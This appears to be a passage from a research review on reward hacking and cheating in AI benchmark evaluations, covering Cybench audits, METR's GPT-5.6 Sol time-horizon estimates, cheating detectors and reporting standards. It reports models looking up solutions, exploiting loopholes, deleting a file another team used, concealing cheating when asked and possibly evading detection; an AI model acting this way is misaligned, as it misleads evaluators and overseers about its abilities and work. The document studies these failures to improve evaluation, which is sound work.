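Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles from past hacking competitions. Solving one means breaking into a system or analysing a file to find a hidden string, called the flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Dreadnode tested 22 models from seven developers on the 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. Every model had the same tools, including web search, and a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

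Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions did not mention cheating. The standard ones told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or the solution. The severe ones listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them meant automatic failure. This produced 1,518 runs. The team excluded 23 of them because Grok 4.20 ended most of its runs under the standard instructions without doing anything.

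Kouremetis and colleagues had a model judge read every run, then used a program to search for telltale patterns that the judge had missed. Where the two disagreed, the judge reviewed the run again, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers added the later steps after finding that the judge overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111.

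Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 41.5% of their runs (210 of 506). Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) included signs of cheating, so only 26.1% of runs were clean passes. All but one of the 22 models cheated at least once, and the exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no runs. Nearly all the cheating involved searching the web for published solutions. The table gives total passes for five of the models, with clean passes in brackets.

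| Model (23 puzzles) | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| All models tested | 41.5% (26.1%) | 42.2% (36.0%) | 36.6% (34.4%) |

Only two of GPT-5.4's ten baseline passes were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. That is accurate for those runs but misleading about what the model can do, because GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly under the standard instructions. In the baseline runs, it had looked up solutions to puzzles that it could often have solved, and a run in which a model looks up the answer doesn't show whether it needed to.

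Removing the cheated passes can therefore make a ranking worse. Claude Opus 4.8 came joint second on baseline passes and eighth on clean baseline passes, but first under the standard instructions, with 20 clean passes. Each model had only one run per puzzle and condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about four puzzles. Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is much larger than that.

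Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. The share of passes with signs of cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7% under the standard instructions and 5.9% under the severe ones. Runs with web lookups fell most, from 161 to 25, while runs in which the model searched the test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. In a shorter version for Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) adds that anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models, but the full paper attributes such increases to chance.

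### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, reported successful cheating in 0.3% of the centre's Cybench runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduced Meerkat, an auditing system that groups similar runs and sends an agent to search the suspicious groups. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Dreadnode's paper concludes that cheating is an order of magnitude worse than these estimates, but the percentages measure different things.

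| Audit of Cybench runs | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Success due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Success with confirmed cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | Success with any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, baseline | The same | All runs | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, severe instructions | The same | Successful runs | 5.9% |

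Different denominators explain only a small part of the gap. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. Measured the same way, Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes come to 15.4%, still about fifty times CAISI's. Meerkat's rate and Dreadnode's 37.1% already have the same denominator.

The definitions differ more. CAISI counted a run only if cheating had produced the solution. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had, for example, searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, so the model may have solved some of the 78 without cheating after a search turned up nothing useful. Kouremetis and colleagues also mention counting failed attempts. That raises their separate estimate that models tried to cheat in 33.0% of baseline runs, but it can't explain the 37.1%, which covers only passes.

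The conditions differed too. Dreadnode gave its models a search tool and, in the baseline, no rule against using it to find solutions, while CAISI's agents had to reach the internet through general coding tools. With the severe instructions, Dreadnode's rate was 5.9%, fairly close to Meerkat's 3.4%. Instructions alone could account for much of the gap between Dreadnode's baseline rate and Meerkat's if the runs Meerkat examined came from evaluations that already discouraged cheating.

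CAISI also reviewed old records, many from weaker models. It found only four successful cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by models such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in one of CAISI's charts had tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess worked.

The choice of tasks can affect the cheating rate as much as any of these factors. With the same review tool, CAISI found successful cheating in 4.8% of runs on its version of CVE-Bench, where several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model exploited. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a larger contrast from METR, which in 2025 found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and over 30% on its research engineering tasks. A cheating rate applies only to a particular combination of model, tasks, tools and instructions, so neither 0.3% nor 37.1% is the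 rate for Cybench in general.

The lower figures are probably also too low even by their own definitions. CAISI confirmed every case by hand, but it warned that its tool could have missed others and calls its rates lower bounds. Stein and colleagues found nearly four times as many cases in Cybench as earlier audits had, which suggests that careful readers still miss some.

Published scores rarely come with any of these figures. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the model reports of all seven developers in their study. Four of the developers evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, but its report did not mention a similar check for cybersecurity.

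Results on a newer benchmark still need an audit. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified. But Kouremetis and colleagues report that another study flagged 18% to 25% of the passes by Claude Opus on SWE-bench Pro because the model had found the fix in the project's stored history.

The people who submit a score are sometimes responsible for the cheating. Stein and colleagues read 364 runs from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The entry had a pass rate of 81.8%. The researchers found that the software around the model had supplied it with instruction files, which the pass rate alone would not have shown. On two tasks, these files clearly contained the graded answers. When the researchers replaced every run that referred to an instruction file with a run from the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7% and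 the entry dropped to 14th place. This may overcorrect, since some of the files may not have contained answers.

### Counting cheated runs both ways

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally counts a cheated run as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and METR (2026) published results for the model under three different rules for counting cheated runs.

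| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheated runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have done them all. If METR found all the cheating, the horizon for honest work should lie between the two estimates. Here they differ by a factor of at least 24, so the score depends heavily on how cheated runs are counted and gives little information about the model's ability. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

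Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is a neutral compromise only if it cheats equally on all kinds of task. Here, discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

Dreadnode's baseline has the same kind of pair, a clean rate of 26.1% and a pass rate of 41.5%. Under its standard instructions, which told models not to cheat, they solved 36.0% cleanly, and this gives a rough estimate of where the true rate lies between the two. It is about two-thirds of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, so for these models, counting every cheated pass as a failure was more misleading than counting it as a success.

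Reporting both scores helps when comparing two methods. Suppose method A scores 50% when cheated runs count as failures and 56% when they count as successes. If method B scores 41% and 47%, A is ahead under either rule. If B scores 41% and 63%, the winner depends on how many of B's cheated tasks it could have solved honestly, and finding out would require rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed.

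METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve it before publication. METR states that their review did not change its conclusions. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, also seems to have been scored under both rules, since gentic.news gives it a horizon of about 5.7 hours under the strict rule and a longer one under the lenient rule.

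### How the reporting rule changes a score

Researchers must decide how to count runs that crash, time out or end with an answer that the grading software can't read, as well as runs that cheated. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses the term "reporting rule" for the whole procedure that turns a set of rollouts into a published score. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30, and crashes on 20 because of a fault in the test software. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 50%, and dropping them gives 62.5%.

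Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and testing models. None shows the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Thirty-one dropped failures without any visible count, 11 included serious failures in the score, and nine logged them elsewhere. (One repository is counted twice because it handled failures in two ways.) The audit covers what software displays by default, so a careful author could still add the missing counts by hand. It also covers popular repositories rather than a random sample.

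The audit lists 37 cases in which two programs gave different results for comparable work. In the best-known example, the language model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. The two programs used different prompts and extracted the answer differently, so the model may have written different answers, and the gap is only partly a matter of reporting.

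Re-grading saved outputs is a cleaner test because only the grading rule changes. On MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, Masters and colleagues got a pass rate of 34.2% or 13.3% from the same runs, depending on how they defined a pass. The 20.9-point gap was the largest they found from re-grading, so it shouldn't be taken as typical. Both definitions may be reasonable, but a paper using the lenient one would appear far ahead of a paper using the strict one. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

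Saved runs can also conflict with their original labels. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public data from GAP, a test of how safely agents use tools, and found that agents had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe, which the safety scores alone could not show.

A second reanalysis, of saved logs from the theorem-proving system COPRA, found that longer searches ended in a proof less often. Hard theorems would produce both long searches and failures, so this doesn't show that searching longer hurts.

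Similar decisions affect the training reward. When the program that computes a reward crashes, the Verifiers library assigns a reward of zero, while TRL, another popular library, treats the reward as missing. Two teams could therefore name the same reward function in their papers but train on different reward values.

### How reliable the detectors are

Both the strict score and the cheating rate depend on finding the cheated runs, and asking the model is not enough to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating had tried to cheat, that the models did not reliably admit this when asked, and that they often did not mention it in their visible reasoning.

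*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. It measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hacked example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
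|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The best results come mostly from short, single answers. On the two datasets of agents using tools over many turns, the four strongest detectors with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacked runs they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Those datasets also differ from the others in length, type of hacking and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the test leaves out the longest runs, where Dreadnode's judge had its problems.

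A detector's accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how well it will work in an audit where cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheated runs and wrongly flags 3.5% of honest ones, roughly like the best detector in the table. If 0.3% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, it will correctly flag 27 and wrongly flag about 349. Only 7% of its alarms will be right, and the apparent cheating rate will be nearly 3.8%. If a third of the runs involve cheating, about 93% of its alarms will be right. CAISI, Dreadnode and the Meerkat team all had people check the flagged cases, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating that was never flagged.

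Small changes to the input had unpredictable effects. Removing the tested model's reasoning from the transcript raised the AUROC of one small Qwen detector from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered another's from 0.977 to 0.950. An auditor who validates a detector on one transcript format can't assume it will work as well on another.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that model judges were highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. Some researchers avoid judges by building tasks in which cheating leaves a clear trace. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted loopholes in command-line tasks so that software could record whether a model used one. Others gave models tasks that could not be passed honestly, so every pass involved cheating. Planting loopholes lets researchers reliably count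 how often models use them, but doesn't show whether models use other loopholes. Impossible tasks reveal successful cheating of any kind, though a model may cheat more often on them than on tasks it can solve.

An auditor also has to distinguish an opportunity to cheat from actual cheating. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined three ways answers could leak in each of nine benchmark set-ups. They couldn't rule out a leak in any of the 27 cases, but they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups. They also built an automatic scorer to detect whether models were reproducing known bug fixes from memory. When they compared it with human labels, they couldn't show that it caught enough real cases, and both of its detections for one model were false. They rightly left the question unresolved, and their experience is a good reason to test a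 detector before publishing its counts.

### How much models differ

A ranking can be misleading when some models cheat more than others, and current models' cheating rates vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's rate over 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

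These rates can't be used to correct scores on another benchmark. Gray Swan's definition includes harm that would not raise a typical score. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Developers also rank differently across tests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates in Gray Swan's results, but Anthropic's models had the highest average rate of any developer in Dreadnode's baseline, at 44.2%. That average fell to 6.5% with the severe instructions. The two tests used different tasks and mostly different models, so their results don't conflict.

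Post-training may itself change how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rates differed sharply between styles of post-training. If a model's pass rate and cheating rate both rise by 10 percentage points after reinforcement learning, comparing pass rates before and after can't show whether the model learned anything besides cheating.

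A low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if the detector would have caught the cheating that occurred. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent and fairly open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that if visible misbehaviour fell sharply in later models, they could have learned to evade detection.

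## Standards for reporting several measures

In many of the cases above, readers would have had reason to doubt the first number if they had seen a second. For example, they can judge Dreadnode's pass rate better if they also see its clean pass rate, and a gain on AIME better if they also see a starting score from the same test set-up. Several groups have proposed which numbers a paper should have to report, but they had different problems in mind, so each proposal covers only some of the failures.

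### A minimum standard for verifiable rewards

Tu and colleagues, who re-ran seven published reasoning models, propose a minimum standard that covers sampling, reliability and contamination.

A paper must state how many answers it sampled per question from the starting model and from the trained one. It must also plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models under the same settings. A curve is harder to manipulate than a single score, because an author who reports only one score can choose the number of attempts that shows the largest gain. If training raises the one-attempt success rate from 20% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the trained model leads by 40 points with one attempt, 48 with two, 38 with four and 17 with eight. Tu and colleagues suggest summarizing each curve by the area under it. That area depends on where the curve stops, so papers would also have to agree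 on a maximum number of attempts.

The standard requires at least three seeds, with the mean and a measure of spread. It doesn't specify whether each seed requires a new training run or only a new test of the same model. Tu and colleagues mention the seeds when they discuss the resources needed for evaluation, which suggests that a new test is enough. Three seeds are also very few for a noisy test. With three results, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. On AIME'24, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points for one starting model, which gives a margin of 12 points. Ten runs would cut the margin to about 3.4 points.

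Every accuracy figure must come with the share of questions left unanswered, the accuracy on questions that both models attempted, and the calibration error. If a language model judged the answers, the authors must also run a stress test by scoring the same outputs again with reworded or reordered instructions and reporting how much the scores change. This test shows whether a result depends on the wording of the judge's prompt, but it can't reveal a bias that persists under every wording, such as one toward tidy bulleted summaries.

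Finally, every benchmark that supports a claim needs a contamination screen. Authors must search the training data for matching text where they can access it, and must also test whether the model can complete partial problems of several lengths. At least one benchmark must show no sign of memorization. A contaminated benchmark can stay in the paper if it is labeled as a test of memory. Outsiders can often run only the partial-problem check. Tu and colleagues used partial problems in their own audit but no fuzzy text matching, which they say would have required access to training data and more infrastructure. Ulurmak and Kurban add that a finding of no contamination applies only to the method and level of access used, so papers should state both.

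Earlier in the paper, Tu and colleagues warn that training on long reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions, and they write that their standard requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of it. The list contains no such requirement, so a paper could meet every item without checking whether the model had become worse at following instructions.

### Reporting an exploit

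None of those items would show that a coding model had edited its tests. In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban list what a defensible report on reward hacking should state:

- the unit of analysis, such as runs, successful runs or tasks
- whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code
- the number of independent runs
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit
- whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed

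The survey gives the list in a single sentence, and nobody seems to have tested it as a standard. But it closely fits the disagreement over Cybench, because Dreadnode and CAISI used different units of analysis and different rules for what counts as cheating. A reader who knew the unit and the rule behind each audit would not have concluded that one had found a hundred times as much cheating as the other.

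Ulurmak and Kurban also want papers to report absolute rates alongside any multiple. On Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, and its reinforcement-trained relative DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times as high, but a reader would learn more from the two rates and a description of the tasks than from the multiple alone, especially as the comparison covers a single family of models.

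The item about closing the loophole is the most useful for comparing methods, because it distinguishes a model that cheated on tasks it could have done from one that could only cheat. It is also the hardest to apply to a learned preference model. Engineers can fix a faulty test and run it again, but a preference model may have no single flaw to fix, because it may overrate length, polish, confidence and many other features at once.

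### Documenting what a system optimizes

A more basic problem is that many papers don't make clear which of their metrics influenced the model. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system optimizes and why. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the idea as a companion to model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets.

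The template has six sections, and the one on the purpose of optimization is the most relevant here. There, designers list the metrics in the reward and explain why they chose them. They separately list any metrics they used to tune the system but left out of the reward. They then name "oversight metrics", which they monitor without optimizing, and explain why each is not in the reward. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in the same domain and how their system avoids them. A later section covers how they scaled and combined the parts of the reward, and the conditions under which each measurement is valid.

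The line about tuning covers a case that the other proposals miss, in which a metric influences a model without being in its reward. For example, researchers may use the metric to choose which checkpoint to publish. Jayadas and colleagues chose checkpoints on the same questions they used to report results, and Pombal and colleagues found that even choosing training data with a metric can distort comparisons that use that metric. A results table rarely shows this influence, but the researchers know about it and could record it in a sentence.

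Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report template for deployed systems whose effects change over time. Their main example is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, and others cover film recommendations and traffic control. They consider the changelog, which records each update and the reason for it, the main difference from other kinds of documentation. Much of the template, such as how users can contest a decision, doesn't apply to a paper that compares two training algorithms. The template also doesn't require comparing methods on the oversight metrics, so a paper could name an excellent independent measure in its Reward Report and still rank the methods by reward.

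### Reward plotted against drift

Plotting reward against drift from the starting model, with one curve per method, would show whether a method is a better optimizer or has just moved further.

In the earlier example, where the starting model earns a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, we can calculate the best possible curve. To reach an average reward of p, any method needs a drift of at least

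K = p ln(p / 0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.9)

Suppose method A reaches a reward of 0.45 with a drift of 0.41, and method B reaches 0.60 with a drift of 0.75, so that both lie on this curve. Suppose method C reaches 0.55 with a drift of 1.0. C's reward is higher than A's, but C is the least efficient of the three, because the curve reaches 0.55 at a drift of only 0.63.

This plot alone doesn't reveal reward hacking, since a method could exploit a faulty scorer efficiently. It needs a second set of curves for an independent measure. Gao and colleagues, for example, scored each model with both a proxy and a gold reward model. The point where the curves diverge shows where optimization stopped helping. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise argue that measuring a claimed gap between a proxy and its target requires an outside measure that isn't just a transformation of the proxy. Verma's *Practical Lessons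 from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a practitioner's account of training on a few graphics processors, mentions a run in which accuracy fell while the reward climbed for 1,302 steps, so the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress.

Drift measures how far a model has moved but not what changed. In the tests by Passaro and colleagues, Flow-GRPO and one version of RAM had nearly the same drift, but Flow-GRPO's images were less varied. Raychev and colleagues got their best gold ratings with the weakest limit on drift, so a journal or conference that set a maximum drift would sometimes exclude the better model.

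### Analysis plans registered in advance

Authors who report many measures can still choose the main one after seeing the results. They can rule this out by publishing their analysis plan before they collect data. Bhatnagar did this for the comparison of image generators, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides a fuller example from language models.

Naboulsi asked whether post-trained models invent citations because evaluators reward answers that look well sourced. Before querying any model, Naboulsi froze a set of 900 questions and registered the hypotheses, the statistical formulas, the rules for excluding data and a title to use for each experiment if it found nothing. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had registered a narrower prediction, that the rate would rise most where fabrication was most tempting.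 That prediction failed with 12 models and again with 15, and Naboulsi reports the failure in the abstract. Without the registered plan, Naboulsi could easily have presented the large overall rise as the original prediction.

Registration also lets readers see how much later corrections changed a result. Naboulsi compared requests for citations with requests for equally long answers, to check that length did not cause the fabrication. The difference was 12.6 points with the registered procedure and 28.4 after corrections to it. The corrections may well be right, but they more than doubled the effect.

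The study doesn't compare training methods, and only one person labelled the examples used to check its model judge, so it is better evidence that registration is practical than that registration improves post-training papers. Registering a plan also doesn't make a measure independent, because authors could register the training reward as their main outcome and still follow the plan.

### Which item exposes which failure

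The table matches six ways of overstating progress with the reporting item most likely to expose each one.

| Failure | Item most likely to expose it | In the standard of Tu and colleagues? | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited preference model | An independent measure, plotted with the reward against drift | No | Errors that the measure shares with the reward |
| Exploited test suite | Access to the tests, the rule for counting exploits, and a rerun with the loophole closed | No | Exploits that nobody detected |
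| Lost diversity | A measure of variety, named as an oversight metric | Partly, through the accuracy curves | Sameness across prompts, if the measure compares only outputs for one prompt |
| More guessing | Share unanswered, accuracy on shared questions, calibration error | Yes | Non-answers that the grading software counts as attempts |
| Weak baseline | The same prompt, settings and number of attempts for both models | Mostly | A shared prompt that suits only the trained model |
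| Lucky seed | Repeated training runs | Unclear | Chance in the choice of test questions |

The accuracy curves can indicate lost diversity because they flatten when a model's answers to a problem are nearly identical and extra attempts add little. But they also flatten when a model solves everything it can on the first attempt, so a flat curve alone doesn't show that diversity was lost. The table omits the contamination screen, which detects leaked test problems, and the registered plan, which reveals a change of measure after the results came in.

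A result that comes from exploiting an image scorer could meet every part of the standard proposed by Tu and colleagues. Suppose a team trains an image generator on PickScore and the model learns to exploit it. The team generates equal numbers of images from the starting and trained models, plots PickScore against the number of images, and repeats the test with three seeds. The trained model leads every time because the exploit is reliable. Image generators don't normally decline a request or state their confidence, so abstention and calibration don't apply. PickScore takes no instructions, so the team has no wording to vary in a stress test. If the prompts are new, the contamination screen finds nothing. The team never has to show the images to people or to a scorer with different errors.

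Tu and colleagues limit their analysis to rewards that software can check, so the gap isn't an oversight. But they write that others can reuse the controls for RLHF, where the reward is a learned preference model. For that use, the standard would need at least one comparison on an independent measure.

### Do more metrics help?

Related metrics often repeat the same error, so reporting more of them may add little evidence. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) provides data on this. An image generator starts from random noise, which affects how good the picture is. Kim and Mills trained a small model to predict the HPSv2 score that each noise pattern would lead to, and had it choose among 100 patterns. They compared the resulting image with an ordinary one for 100 prompts.

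With the best version of the predictor, the chosen image scored higher than the ordinary one on 58 prompts under HPSv2, 61 under its successor HPSv3, 56 under PickScore and only 43 under ImageReward. If the scorers' results were unrelated, HPSv2 and PickScore would both give the chosen image the higher score on about 32 prompts, but they did so on 41. For PickScore and ImageReward, the expected number is 24 and the actual number was 27. Some of the agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore therefore comes from similarity between the two scorers, so a table with both gives less support than one with two independent measures would.

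Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore make better training targets than ImageReward, because gains on them carry over to other metrics more often. The same reasoning would be a poor way to choose a metric for checking the result. A metric that usually rises with the training reward is a weak check, so disagreement between ImageReward and the training reward is more informative. The counts can't show which scorer is right, because that would require human ratings of the same images.

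The objection is sound if all the columns are related to the reward, but it doesn't apply to an independent measure. So an easy improvement is to label each column in a results table by what it shares with the reward. A correction such as MintAdjust can extract some more information from related metrics, but only where their errors differ.

A longer table also gives authors more chances to find a metric that favors their method. If a method is no better than its baseline and a paper tests six unrelated metrics at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. Related metrics lower that chance but don't remove it. Kim and Mills's results show that the choice of metric can matter a lot even without false positives. The same images score better than the baseline on most prompts with three scorers, but on only a minority with the fourth. Wang and colleagues dropped one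 rating from GDRO's corrected score after seeing which way it moved.

It is better to name one main measure in advance and publish the rest alongside it. Reporting fewer metrics would not fix the problem, because an author could choose the most flattering one before writing the paper and leave the others out. The same goes for the number of attempts. For tests of attacks on safety training, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that researchers set the number of attempts before the evaluation and report results for a series of them.

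Any standard check may also become a new target. This has already begun with diversity in image generation, where one version of DFR trains on half of DreamSim and its main evaluation uses the other half. A low calibration error is just as easy to achieve. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and states a confidence of 30% every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

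The number of training runs, the sampling settings and the list of metrics used in tuning are much less exposed to this problem because they are facts about the study. Authors can misstate them, but training a model can't improve them. Measured quantities such as diversity, calibration and a second judge's score can all be included in a reward, which makes them less useful as checks. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of test items, which allows comparison over time, with new ones that developers haven't seen. Private test items leak less, but outsiders can't inspect them for errors.

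### What repeated runs cost

The most practical objection is cost, which applies mainly to repeated training. Testing a model on more questions usually costs much less and can matter a great deal. Verma describes an evaluation in which the ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. This is unsurprising, since the margin of error for a score near 50% is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4 points with 500.

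*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how many extra training runs full repetition can require. Its method trains a model on a rubric and shifts weight toward the criteria the model doesn't yet meet. The paper compares six ways of combining the criteria on three base models in two domains, which implies 36 trained models. Training each one three times would take another 72 runs, and the paper cites the cost of training as the reason for not repeating all the runs.

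A paper doesn't have to repeat every training run. Training Focal Reward and the strongest competing method two more times each in both domains, using the smallest base model, would have added eight runs and given a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Passaro and colleagues repeated the training for only some of their methods, and Jayadas and colleagues repeated it for all of theirs by using a very small model. Chance variation may differ in larger models, so a small experiment can't provide their error bars, but it can show that a one-point lead is within the normal range of variation.

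This information would have helped readers judge Focal Reward's results. Focal Reward beat the strongest rival in all 18 comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, and its narrowest win was 0.24 points on Arena-Hard. On the same benchmark with the largest model, two versions of Focal Reward that differed only in their initial weights scored 84.0 and 88.7. That difference may come from the weights or from chance. Noise alone is unlikely to explain all 18 wins, but they are far from independent because the benchmarks in each domain share the same trained models.

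### Whether required checklists change papers

Conferences could make these items compulsory. In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with every submission. The programme also included a policy on sharing code and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Its organizers, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), report the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*.

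Most authors were willing to define a metric precisely, but many saw no need to report its uncertainty. For 87% of submissions, authors answered that they had clearly defined the measure they used, but for 36% they answered that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, so at least 27% were non-theory papers for which authors said error bars did not apply.

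Code sharing changed more, rising from fewer than half of accepted papers in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, under a policy that expected code but didn't require it. The policy may have caused some of the rise, but sharing was already becoming more common, and another conference that only encouraged it reached 67% the same year. Shared code also helps only if someone looks at it, and reviewers said they had done so in 2,255 (43%) of the 5,298 responses that noted the presence of code.

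About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, but it may be easier to answer "yes" for a good paper. The answers may also be unreliable. When authors answered that they had provided code at submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in only 71.5% of cases, though reviewers may have missed the code in some of the rest. Pineau and colleagues state that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. They point to better results in medicine, where a checklist for randomized trials made reporting more complete on 22 items, but a complete report can still describe a poor comparison.

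More recent counts suggest that error bars remain uncommon. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Half of the 42 papers in Zhang's audit reported no evidence of uncertainty. Neither count compares similar papers with and without a checklist, so neither can show whether checklists work.

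The *Focal Reward* paper shows how an author can comply with a checklist without resolving the main uncertainty. The current NeurIPS checklist includes a question about whether a paper suitably reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Huang and colleagues answered "yes", explaining that they had averaged the main results over several evaluation runs but had not repeated all the training runs, and that they would add repeated runs to the final version where feasible. The checklist prompted this honest explanation, but a reader who counted only "yes" answers would group the paper with one that had trained every model five times. Separate questions about repeated evaluation and repeated training would distinguish the two papers.

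The larger gap is that each checklist omits most of the concerns researchers have raised about evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers about evaluation and identified 22 recurring concerns. The NeurIPS checklist addresses six of them and the ACL checklist eight. Neither has an item on whether a test measures the intended ability, whether a better score leads to better results for users, or how leaderboards can mislead. Dhar and colleagues counted a concern as covered if a checklist item addressed any part of it, so these totals may overstate coverage.

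A paper that compared methods only on their training reward could therefore satisfy every item on the NeurIPS checklist. The checklist would expose such papers if it also asked whether the authors used any reported metric, or one built on the same data or model, to train the model, choose a checkpoint or select outputs. Authors already know the answer, so responding would take almost no effort. They would not have to add an independent measure, but reviewers could see at once if a paper had none.

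## Standards for showing outputs and human judgements

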